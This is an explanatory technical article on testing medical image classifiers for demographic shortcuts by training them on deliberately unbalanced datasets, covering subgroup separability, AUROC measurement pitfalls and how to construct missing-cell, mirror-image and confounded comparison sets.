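# Unbalanced training data as a test for demographic shortcuts in medical image classifiers

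## What an unbalanced training set can test

A medical image classifier takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and outputs the probability that the patient has a particular disease. These classifiers often make more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained classifiers on chest X-rays and found gaps of up to 30% between younger and older adults in how often the classifiers missed disease. One suspected cause is that a classifier relies partly on signs of the patient's age, sex or race instead of signs of disease. Researchers can test for this by deliberately leaving one kind of patient out of the training data and checking what the classifier predicts for those patients.

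In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence Bias in Retinal Diagnostics*, Burlina, Joshi and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It had to detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes) serious enough to need a referral. The training photographs showed healthy and diseased eyes from lighter-skinned people but only healthy eyes from darker-skinned people, whose retinas also tend to be darker. This setup tests what the classifier outputs for a diseased eye from a darker-skinned patient.

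A classifier could fit every training photograph by looking for damage in all retinas, or by calling every dark retina healthy and looking for damage only in the light ones. These two rules give opposite answers on the diseased dark retinas that Burlina and colleagues held back from training, so the classifier's errors on those eyes are evidence about which rule it learned.

### Training, testing and shortcuts

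Most image classifiers are neural networks, which calculate their output using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual layout. Successive layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers called features (1,024 of them in one common design). A last layer, the prediction layer, multiplies each feature by a weight and combines the results into a probability. During training, the computer runs the network on thousands of labelled images, compares each output with the correct diagnosis and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The network can therefore come to rely on any feature that reduces the error, even one unrelated to the disease.

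In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under other conditions. A medical classifier uses a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but isn't evidence of the disease. The shortcut fails once the association between the feature and the diagnosis changes.

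The best-known medical example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) noticed that many of the collapsed lungs a classifier missed had no drain. In their test images, 80% of the collapsed lungs had one. A drain shows that somebody has already made the diagnosis, so a classifier that relies on drains does worst on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

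A patient's sex or skin tone can serve as a shortcut, just as the drain can. The classifier may be able to detect it from the image even if it isn't given as an input. The patients at risk are those whose disease is unusual for their group. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of men with breast cancer and dark-skinned people with melanoma.

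Ordinary testing does not catch such shortcuts. Developers usually split their pictures at random, train on one part and test on the other. The test pictures are new to the network but have the same statistical patterns as the training pictures. If most collapsed lungs in the training part come with a drain, most of those in the test part do too, and the shortcut still works. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Testing it on more pictures with the original layout would not have revealed this.

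The retinal case works the same way. Suppose a developer had only the unbalanced set of photographs and held some out at random for testing. None of the test photographs would show a diseased eye from a darker-skinned person, so calling all dark retinas healthy would not lower a classifier's test accuracy.

### Four kinds of training set

A two-by-two table makes the design easier to see. Its rows are the values of an *attribute*, meaning a patient characteristic such as sex, age group, race or skin tone. (In some experiments a technical feature, such as the type of scanner, stands in for it.) Its columns are the diagnoses. Each combination of attribute and diagnosis is a *cell*. For the retinal classifier the table looks like this:

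| | Healthy | Diseased |
|---|---|---|
| **Lighter-skinned** | training and test | training and test |
| **Darker-skinned** | training and test | test only |

Researchers can fill or empty the cells of the training set in other ways, and four arrangements matter most. The patient numbers below are invented. The last column gives the association strength, φ, the correlation between attribute and diagnosis.

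| Training set | Lighter, healthy | Lighter, diseased | Darker, healthy | Darker, diseased | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Missing-cell | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Missing-group | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Fully confounded | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |

φ is the number of darker-skinned diseased patients times the number of lighter-skinned healthy ones, minus the product of the other two cells, all divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. For the missing-cell set this is (0 × 1,000 − 1,000 × 1,000) / √(2,000 × 1,000 × 2,000 × 1,000) = −0.5. The minus sign means only that disease is more common among the lighter-skinned patients in this set.

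In a **balanced set**, the disease is equally common in every group, so knowing a patient's group doesn't by itself help predict the diagnosis. The groups can differ in size. For example, a set is balanced if 600 of 3,000 lighter-skinned patients and 100 of 500 darker-skinned patients have the disease, because the rate is 20% in both groups.

A **missing-cell set** lacks exactly one cell, in this case diseased patients with darker skin. Half of the lighter-skinned patients are diseased and half are not, so a network cannot fit the training data using skin tone alone and has to learn something about the disease. It may not apply that knowledge to darker-skinned patients, because the training data do not require it to. Kina and Petersen (2026) point out in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that ordinary training pushes a classifier's probabilities towards the rate of disease in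 each group. In this set the rate among darker-skinned patients is zero, so a network that outputs "healthy" for all of them makes no errors on them in training.

A **missing-group set** leaves out a whole group, healthy and diseased, and tests something different from less drastic imbalances. If all the training patients have lighter skin, skin tone does not vary, so the network cannot learn any link between skin tone and disease. If it then fails on darker-skinned patients, the likelier reason is that their pictures are unfamiliar. *Change is Hard* (2023), which compares ways training and test populations can differ, accordingly lists attributes that are absent from training separately from spurious correlations. Leaving out a group does not always lead to failure. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026), models trained on one sex alone showed no gap in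 performance between male and female patients.

In a **fully confounded set**, attribute and diagnosis always go together, so two cells are empty and the network can fit the training data without learning anything about the disease. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) built sets of this kind from breast MRI scans. In one, the images with tumours came from scanners with one magnetic field strength and the images without tumours from scanners with another. A standard network classified 99% of the validation images correctly, because these shared the association, but only 52% of the images in a test set without it, which is close to guessing. In another set, the tumour images all came from Caucasian patients and the tumour-free images all from Asian patients, and accuracy fell less, from 85% to 72%. The same type of network, trained on a small random sample with no built-in association,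 reached 77% on the test images, so the confounding by ethnicity may have lowered test accuracy by as little as five points. Even a perfect association does not force a network to rely on the attribute, and the degree of reliance seems to depend on the attribute.

The design comes from general image recognition. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds collection by pasting birds onto backgrounds so that only 56 of 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. The researchers also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men were already rare.

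### Measuring the errors

Three measures recur in this research. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients that the classifier labels as diseased, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients that it labels as healthy. Both depend on a threshold, the predicted probability above which the classifier labels a patient as diseased. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A within-group AUROC compares only patients from the same group.

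In an invented example with ten patients and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier has learned a fair amount about the disease, but it also halves the score of everyone with darker skin.

| | Scores, diseased | Scores, healthy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Within-group AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lighter-skinned** | 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.56, 0.36 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.83 |
| **Darker-skinned** | 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.18 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.83 |

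The classifier misses every diseased patient with darker skin, yet the within-group AUROC is the same in both rows. Each group has six possible pairs of a diseased and a healthy patient, and the diseased patient scores higher in five of them. Halving all the scores in a group does not change their order, so a researcher who looked only at within-group AUROC would miss the problem.

Comparing patients across groups does reveal the problem. Every diseased lighter-skinned patient scores higher than every healthy darker-skinned one, which gives an AUROC of 1. Between diseased darker-skinned patients and healthy lighter-skinned ones, the AUROC is 0.17, far worse than guessing. Pooling all ten patients gives a mediocre 0.71, so the pooled AUROC alone would not reveal either extreme. Real classifiers can show a similar gap: Kina and Petersen report 0.995 and 0.226 for the corresponding cross-group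 comparisons with chest drains.

For this reason, a single figure from a balanced test set is not enough. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained a network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on X-rays in which effusion and sex matched in 95% of cases. They also trained it to predict sex, which may have made sex easier to exploit. The AUROC was 0.79 on a balanced test set, where the shortcut's benefit on some combinations of sex and diagnosis offset its harm on others, but 0.46 on a test set with the association reversed. When they showed the network the rare combinations more often during training, the AUROC on the reversed set rose to 0.84, so those images were not simply too hard to classify.

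The size of the gap varies between classifiers. The one that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had an AUROC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model on the same public collection of X-rays and measured 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without, though they also found errors in the drain labels.

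### Visible, encoded and used

Arguments about demographic shortcuts often conflate three claims: that the image contains information about a patient's demographic group, that the network encodes this information, and that its diagnoses depend on it.

Here, an attribute is *visible* if a model trained to tell the groups apart can do so from the images alone. Whether people can see the difference is a poor guide to whether a model can. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton et al., 2025) calls race and sex "invisible" in brain scans because people can hardly make them out, although neural networks identify both with high accuracy.

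A diagnostic network *encodes* the attribute if its internal features contain information about it. To check this, researchers usually freeze the trained network and replace its prediction layer with a new one trained to predict, say, race instead of disease. Yang and colleagues did this for classifiers of X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs and found substantial information about patients' demographics in all of them.

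As Glocker and colleagues explain, this does not show that the classifiers *use* the attribute. A network that sorts objects by colour might also record shape in its features. A new prediction layer could then read off the shape perfectly, even though the original layer may give those features no weight. Encoding is therefore necessary for use but not sufficient. They compare the check to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, where a negative result rules out the condition but a positive result means little.

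Brown and colleagues supported this by comparing networks whose features revealed a patient's age about equally well, to within roughly nine years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in networks trained on a balanced set, compared with 47% in those trained on a set in which age and disease were correlated. Encoding is still relevant, since Yang and colleagues found that classifiers with stronger encoding of age also tended to have larger gaps between age groups (a correlation of 0.82 in one task). But a tendency across many classifiers doesn't show that any particular one uses age as a shortcut.

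Training on an unbalanced set tests whether a classifier uses a demographic attribute to make its diagnoses. The researcher changes how often the attribute and the diagnosis occur together in the training data, then checks how the classifier's diagnoses change, without having to interpret its features. The network can only take this shortcut if the images contain information about the attribute.

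Creating the association deliberately also avoids a problem with ordinary clinical data, where an attribute may have a real connection to the disease. Melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin, as Brown and colleagues note, so using skin tone to classify it may be partly justified. Using skin tone has no such justification in the retinal training set. Darker-skinned people do get diabetic retinopathy, and images of their diseased eyes were missing only because the researchers had removed them.

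## Checking whether the images reveal the attribute

A network that can't distinguish dark retinas from light ones can't learn to classify all the dark ones as healthy. Before training on a missing-cell set, researchers therefore need to know how well a network can recognise the attribute.

To check whether the images reveal the attribute, researchers train a classifier on the same kind of images to predict the attribute instead of the disease, then calculate its AUROC on patients held out from training. An AUROC of 0.5 means the classifier can't separate the groups at all. Unlike the encoding check described earlier, this check trains the whole network on the attribute, so it measures what a network can extract from the images.

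Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, call the result *subgroup separability*. They measured it for eleven combinations of image collection and attribute, training ten networks for each, and found a wide range:

| Images (collection) | Attribute | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs (PAPILA) | Sex | 0.64 |
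| Skin images (HAM10000) | Sex | 0.72 |
| Skin images (HAM10000) | Age, under 60 or older | 0.80 |
| Retinal photographs (PAPILA) | Age, under 60 or older | 0.81 |
| Skin images (Fitzpatrick17k) | Skin tone, lighter or darker | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Age, under 60 or older | 0.92 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | Age, under 60 or older | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Race, White or non-White | 0.94 |
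| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | Race, White or non-White | 0.95 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Sex | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | Sex | 0.99 |

### Which attributes networks can recognise

The high figures for race surprised radiologists, who generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The X-ray and CT classifiers also worked on images from other hospitals. They looked for a simple explanation but found none. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65.

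Removing visible pigment from an image may not hide a patient's race from a network. In *Not Color Blind*, Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained networks to distinguish Black from White infants using retinal photographs, where pigment is visible, and reached an AUROC above 0.99. When they used another network to reduce each photograph to a grey map of its blood vessels, the AUROC per infant was still 0.995. Their leading explanation is that the vessel-mapping network, whose training images came mostly from White babies, traced vessels differently in darker eyes. The test set had only 70 infants, all with healthy retinas, but the result makes it plausible that a network could recognise the groups in the diabetic retinopathy experiment.

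Achara and colleagues tested two types of network on three collections of brain MRI scans. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's members that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right. F1 was around 0.9 for sex. For race, it was 0.97 to 0.99 for White participants and 0.77 to 0.93 for Black participants. The three test sets contained only 17, 39 and 33 Black people, so a few individuals could noticeably shift the scores for Black participants. F1 also tends to be lower for a rare group even when the classifier separates the groups equally well, so these scores aren't directly comparable with AUROCs.

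*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey so far, covering 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients and 25 organs. The average AUROC was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race, but it varied widely by organ. For race it ranged from 0.53 in the pancreas to 0.79 in skin, and for sex from 0.59 in the pancreas to 0.97 in the stomach. How well an attribute can be predicted from one kind of image is therefore weak evidence of how well it can be predicted from another.

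If a disease is more common in one group, a classifier can partly guess the group by recognising the disease. When Chen and colleagues compared only patients with similar diagnoses, the average AUROCs fell by just 0.01 to 0.02, so differences in diagnosis explained little of the result. The problem would be severe in a missing-cell set, because every diseased patient belongs to the same group. It is safer to measure separability on a balanced set, and to check it separately among healthy and diseased patients.

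### What a low score means

A high AUROC on held-out patients shows that the images contain information about the attribute, but a low one shows only that this classifier didn't find much. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, obtained an AUROC of 0.66 for race, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.79. They had 1,296 patients, of whom 9% were Black, whereas Gichoya and colleagues had tens of thousands. The AUROC for age was also lower in the small collection, at 0.72, than in two large ones, at 0.90 and 0.95. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that Jabbour and colleagues' pretraining method also lowered the score for race. The weak result for sex in PAPILA calls for similar caution, since that collection has only 420 photographs.

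How well the attribute can be predicted also depends on the network. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) tested this on CheXpert X-rays by training a linear classifier on the features of each of three general-purpose image models. The AUROC for race was 0.68, 0.76 and 0.78 for the three models, well below the 0.94 that Jones and colleagues reached by training a whole network to predict race.

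The most useful measurement for the later test therefore comes from a network of the same type as the diagnostic classifier, trained on a similar number of images. A larger network trained on more data might detect a difference that this one misses, but it would be a different classifier and would need its own test.

### How separability determines who is harmed

Jones and colleagues worked out what separability does when the training labels are biased. They considered underdiagnosis, where some diseased patients in one group carry the label "healthy". Call the groups A and B, and suppose that B is the underdiagnosed one. The law of total probability splits the chance that an image has a disease label into two parts:

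P(disease | image) = P(disease | image, A) × P(A | image) + P(disease | image, B) × P(B | image)

The first factor in each term is the relationship between images and labels within that group. The second is a weight, the probability that a patient with this image belongs to the group. Training pushes a network's output towards the left-hand side of the equation, which reflects any wrong labels in the training data.

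If separability is high, the image reveals the patient's group. For a patient from B, the weight on B is close to 1 and the weight on A is close to 0, so the network can learn a separate rule for each group. The network then reproduces the underdiagnosis in B and leaves A mostly unaffected.

If separability is low, the image contains almost no information about the group, so the network has to apply the same mixture of the two rules to everyone. Jones and colleagues weighted the groups equally in this case. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) instead weights each group by its share of the patients, so bad labels in a small group have little influence.

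Suppose the groups are equally large, a quarter of the diseased patients in B have the wrong label, and the threshold is 0.5. If an image would get a probability of 0.60 with correct labels, the biased labels reduce this to 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 within B.

| | Patient from A | Patient from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups fully separable** | 0.60, called diseased | 0.45, called healthy |
| **Groups not separable** | 0.525, called diseased | 0.525, called diseased |

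If the groups are not separable, the correct labels in A partly protect the patient from B. But if the correct probability were 0.55, both patients would get 0.48 and the network would call both healthy. Fairness metrics would not reveal this harm, because they compare error rates between groups and both groups would be harmed equally.

### Testing the prediction with wrong labels

Jones and colleagues tested this on all eleven combinations in the first table. In each, they picked one group (women, people aged 60 or over, non-White patients or people with darker skin) and relabelled a random 25% of its diseased patients as healthy. They trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on the original labels.

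In the five combinations with separability below 0.9, accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount for either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group mostly kept its accuracy. The exception was sex in the MIMIC X-rays, where accuracy for men also fell significantly. Jones and colleagues believe that the network had learned separate rules for men and women, so it had fewer examples to learn each from.

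They also ran the encoding check on the trained classifiers. The features of classifiers trained on biased labels revealed more about the attribute where separability was higher, but there was no significant association for classifiers trained on the original labels.

These results fit the theory, but all six combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays and all five below it are retinal or skin images, which differ in other ways. Disease is far more common in the X-ray collections, so relabelling a quarter of the diseased patients changed roughly 16% to 24% of the affected group's labels there, compared with 3% to 8% in the others. That alone could make the loss of accuracy larger for the X-rays. The retinal and skin collections are also much smaller, which makes a real loss harder to detect.

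A later experiment avoids this problem by varying separability within one collection of mammograms. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise dense breast tissue. In one version, they grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, and a network could tell the three groups apart perfectly (AUROC 1.00). In the other, they assigned the images to three groups at random, and a network could do no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). They then mislabelled 30% of the patients in one category of dense tissue, in one group at a time.

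When the affected group was images from Fujifilm scanners (2.7% of the total), its sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.75, and sensitivity for the other manufacturers hardly changed. When the affected group was one of the three random groups, sensitivity stayed at about 0.91 in all three, but only if the researchers chose the classification threshold using correct labels. If they chose it using labels with the same bias, sensitivity fell to about 0.83 in all three, including the two whose training labels were correct. The theory predicts this evenly spread harm.

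Group size also mattered. Hologic scanners supplied 89% of the images, and mislabelling those images lowered sensitivity for all three manufacturers when the threshold came from biased labels. High separability therefore doesn't guarantee that mislabelling one group harms only that group.

### Removing patients instead of mislabelling them

These results do not apply directly to a missing-cell set, which has no wrong labels. Mislabelling trains a network to call some visible disease healthy, whereas removing a cell gives it no examples of disease in that group.

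The same formula shows that unbalanced training data can still affect predictions when the groups are not separable. The missing-cell set from the earlier table has 1,000 patients in each of its three filled cells. For an image equally typical of healthy and diseased eyes, if the groups are fully separable, these data imply a probability of disease of 0.5 for a lighter-skinned patient and 0 for a darker-skinned one. If the groups are not separable, the probability is one third for both, because 1,000 of the 3,000 training patients have the disease. In a balanced set it would be 0.5 for both. As with mislabelling, low separability spreads any harm across the groups.

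Images with unmistakable damage, by contrast, all have a disease label in the training set if the groups are not separable, so the network should classify them correctly in both groups. Removal does less harm here than mislabelling, because no training label contradicts the correct answer. If the groups are separable, the training set contains no darker-skinned patient with such an image, so P(disease | image, darker-skinned) is undefined. The formula therefore can't predict how the network will classify such a patient's image, and researchers have to run the test to find out.

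Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, came closer to the missing-cell design. Using the same eleven combinations, they biased some training sets by dropping patients from one group instead of changing labels. However, they compared ordinary training with a method designed to remove information about the attribute. The difference between the two methods does not measure how much accuracy an ordinary network loses when patients are missing.

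### Interpreting a null result

Suppose a network trained on a missing-cell set does as well on the missing patients as one trained on a balanced set. If separability is high, this is real evidence that the network did not rely on the attribute, since the shortcut was available and using it would not have hurt training performance. If separability is close to 0.5, the same result is very weak evidence, because the network could not have taken the shortcut. The test then doesn't show whether the network would have relied on an attribute it could recognise, such as sex in chest X-rays.

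Intermediate values are harder to interpret because the AUROC is an average over patients. With an AUROC of 0.7, a network may identify the group of some patients easily and do no better than chance on the rest. A shortcut could then harm the identifiable patients while barely changing the result for the group as a whole. A null result in this range is therefore weak evidence against a shortcut, especially if the test set contains few patients from the missing cell.

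## Building the training and comparison sets

Once a network can tell the demographic groups apart, researchers have to decide how many patients with and without the disease to include from each group in the training set. Removing all the patients in one group who have the disease, or all who don't, also changes the size of that group, the overall rate of disease, or both. These changes could affect the classifier's errors by themselves, so researchers need to train the same network on several sets and compare the results.

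### From four counts to φ

Call the groups 0 and 1. Let D₀ and H₀ be the numbers of diseased and healthy patients in group 0, and D₁ and H₁ the numbers in group 1. In these symbols, the formula for φ given earlier is

φ = (D₁H₀ − D₀H₁) / √[(D₀ + H₀)(D₁ + H₁)(D₀ + D₁)(H₀ + H₁)]

A positive φ means disease is more common in group 1. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) used this formula to design the training sets in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic scanners send laser pulses into the body and record the sound waves the tissue gives off. The networks had to detect narrowed leg arteries, and the two groups were patients scanned on different machines.

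The formula becomes much simpler if half of the N patients are diseased and half belong to each group. Group 1 then has as many members as there are diseased patients, so D₁ + H₁ = D₁ + D₀, which means that H₁ = D₀. By the same reasoning, H₀ = D₁. The top of the fraction becomes D₁² − D₀², or (D₁ − D₀)(D₁ + D₀), and the bottom becomes N²/4. Since D₁ + D₀ = N/2, φ equals (D₁ − D₀) / (N/2). Solving for the counts gives

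D₁ = H₀ = N(1 + φ)/4

D₀ = H₁ = N(1 − φ)/4

For 1,200 patients and φ = 0.75, the two larger cells hold 525 patients each and the two smaller ones 75 each.

Under these conditions, nobody can empty exactly one cell. D₀ and H₁ are always equal, so when one reaches zero the other does too, and the set is fully confounded. A researcher who wants a missing-cell set has to give up equal groups, equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, or both. Here are three ways to do it with 1,200 patients:

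| What stays equal | Group 0, healthy | Group 0, diseased | Group 1, healthy | Group 1, diseased | Share diseased | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased and healthy totals | 300 | 600 | 300 | 0 | 50% | −0.58 |
| Group sizes | 300 | 300 | 600 | 0 | 25% | −0.58 |
| The three filled cells | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 33% | −0.50 |

You can't tell from φ whether a cell is empty. With 1,000 healthy and 100 diseased patients in group 0 and 100 healthy patients in group 1, φ is only −0.09, even though group 1 has no diseased patients. The set with cells of 525 and 75 patients has a far stronger association but no empty cell. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* that describing the shares of four cells takes three numbers. Reporting all four counts is clearer than reporting φ alone.

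### Why using the attribute is optimal

Bayes' theorem shows what these counts do to a classifier. Write x for the image and a for the patient's group. The log-odds of disease (the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of health) split into two terms:

log [P(diseased | x, a) / P(healthy | x, a)] = log [p(x | diseased, a) / p(x | healthy, a)] + log [P(diseased | a) / P(healthy | a)]

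The first term, the image evidence, measures how much more typical the image is of diseased patients than of healthy patients in the same group. The second term depends only on how common the disease is in that group.

In the set with φ = 0.75, group 1 has 525 diseased and 75 healthy patients, so its second term is log 7, or 1.95. For group 0, the term is −1.95. Suppose an image is four times as likely among diseased patients as among healthy ones. If every combination of group and diagnosis had the same number of patients, the probability of disease would be 0.80 for a patient from either group. In this set, it is 0.97 for group 1 and 0.36 for group 0. With a threshold of 0.5, patients from the two groups would get opposite diagnoses from the same image evidence.

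Both probabilities are correct for patients drawn in the same proportions as the training set. A network that ignored the group would make larger errors in training than one that used it. If the network can recognise a patient's group, using it is therefore optimal for data like the training set. Pan and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a simplified model where the features are normally distributed. In that model, the weights of the best linear classifier depend on the share of training patients in each cell.

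In the extreme case, a cell is empty. If the training set has no diseased patients in group 1, P(diseased | a) is zero for that group and the second term goes to minus infinity. No finite amount of image evidence can outweigh that, so the optimal rule for such data is to call everyone in group 1 healthy. The first term can't be estimated for group 1 either, because there are no images of its diseased patients.

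A network could fill this gap by assuming that disease looks the same in both groups. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) derives the log-odds of disease for a case of this kind, where the disease features and the attribute features are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. The result is the log-odds given the disease features alone, plus the log-odds given the attribute features alone, minus the overall log-odds of disease. A network could learn the disease term from group 0 and apply it to group 1, but the training data contain no evidence about whether the assumption holds for group 1.

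Real networks have finite weights and are trained for a limited time, so they don't output a log-odds of minus infinity and may still classify some diseased patients from group 1 correctly.

### Five training sets of the same size

Each set in the following design has 1,200 images, one per patient. The last column gives the training accuracy of the best rule that uses only the attribute, which assigns each patient the more common diagnosis in their group.

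| Training set | Group 0, healthy | Group 0, diseased | Group 1, healthy | Group 1, diseased | φ | Attribute-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 50% |
| Missing-cell | 300 | 600 | 300 | 0 | −0.58 | 75% |
| Mirror image | 600 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0.58 | 75% |
| Missing-group | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 50% |
| Fully confounded | 0 | 600 | 600 | 0 | −1 | 100% |

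In the missing-cell set, the attribute-only rule labels everyone in group 0 diseased and everyone in group 1 healthy. It is correct for 600 patients in group 0 and 300 in group 1, or 900 out of 1,200. On a test set with equal cells, any attribute-only rule scores exactly 50%, because half of each group is diseased and the rule assigns the same label to everyone in a group.

A network trained on the missing-cell set has a better option than looking only at the attribute. Suppose it can learn to recognise the disease well enough to be right about 80% of the patients in every cell. It could apply this skill to everyone, or apply it to group 0 and call all of group 1 healthy:

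| Rule | Accuracy on the missing-cell training set | Accuracy on a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute only | 75% | 50% |
| Disease only | 80% | 80% |
| Disease in group 0, everyone in group 1 healthy | 85% | 65% |

The mixed rule raises training accuracy by five points but lowers accuracy on the balanced test by fifteen. Its test accuracy of 65% is above the attribute-only benchmark of 50%, yet it misses every diseased patient in group 1. Beating the benchmark therefore shows only that the network learned something about the disease. To detect a mixed rule, researchers have to check accuracy in each of the four cells.

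It can also help to compute φ with the classifier's output in place of the true diagnosis. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports this figure for gender and predicted label as the Matthews correlation coefficient. On the balanced test set, φ would be −1 for the attribute-only rule, −0.58 for the mixed rule and 0 for the disease-only rule.

The balanced set is the main comparison for the missing-cell set. Both contain 600 diseased and 600 healthy patients, including 300 healthy patients from group 1. The missing-cell set differs only in replacing the 300 diseased patients from group 1 with 300 more from group 0. This also makes two thirds of group 0 diseased, which raises its second term from 0 to log 2, or 0.69. A network that recognises the groups will therefore tend to raise more false alarms in group 0 as well.

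The reference set doesn't have to be perfectly balanced. Pan and colleagues trained networks on 343 mixes of the four cells for each of several image and text collections, and many unbalanced mixes did about as well as the balanced one. None of these mixes had an empty cell, though, so this isn't evidence that removing a whole cell is harmless.

The mirror-image set has the same group 1 size and overall disease rate as the missing-cell set, but it leaves out group 1's healthy patients instead of its diseased ones. A network that uses the attribute should miss disease in group 1 when trained on the missing-cell set and produce false positives there when trained on the mirror-image set. If a network does poorly on group 1 only because it was trained on few of its members, there is no particular reason to expect opposite errors from the two sets.

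Researchers can't always build both biased sets. In their study of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, Achara and colleagues built two sets biased by sex but only one biased by race, because they had too few Black patients. For the same reason, the race set was less imbalanced than the sex sets. They tested on data with the association reversed rather than on balanced data. This makes a shortcut easier to notice in overall accuracy, but it leaves few test patients with the combinations of demographic group and diagnosis that were common in training.

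The missing-group set shows how much harm comes from unfamiliarity alone. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, keeping the total fixed. Their classifier for fluid around the lungs did equally well on older patients whether or not this data included any. In a collection of skin images from several sources, accuracy on one source was almost 10% lower when the researchers left that source out of the training data. In general, technical differences such as the X-ray view mattered more than demographic ones.

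These figures probably understate the effect of leaving a group out of training entirely. In the main experiments, Alloula and colleagues trained each network on a random sample that included all groups, then retrained only its last layer. When they retrained the whole network or started from scratch, the effect of a group's share of the training data on the error was up to ten times as large. A missing-cell experiment has the same weakness if the network's earlier training included patients from the missing cell.

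The fully confounded set tests whether the network can learn the shortcut at all. If a network trained on it performs equally well in all four test cells, a null result from the missing-cell set is much less informative.

### Choosing the patients

Many collections contain several images of each patient, so researchers should assign patients, not images, to training or testing. Achara and colleagues did this, as did Bender and colleagues. It is especially important with a missing-cell set. Suppose a patient in group 1 had a clear X-ray in January and pneumonia in March. If the January image is in the training set and the March image is in the test set, the network may recognise the patient's anatomy and label the March image "healthy" too. The error would look like a demographic shortcut even if the network did not use the patient's group.

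The 300 replacements from group 0 should also resemble the patients they replace in everything except the attribute. If the removed patients had advanced disease and the replacements have early disease, the network learns about a different stage of the disease from the missing-cell set than from the balanced set. A simple solution is to replace each removed patient with someone from group 0 who is in the same age band, was imaged on the same type of scanner and has equally severe disease.

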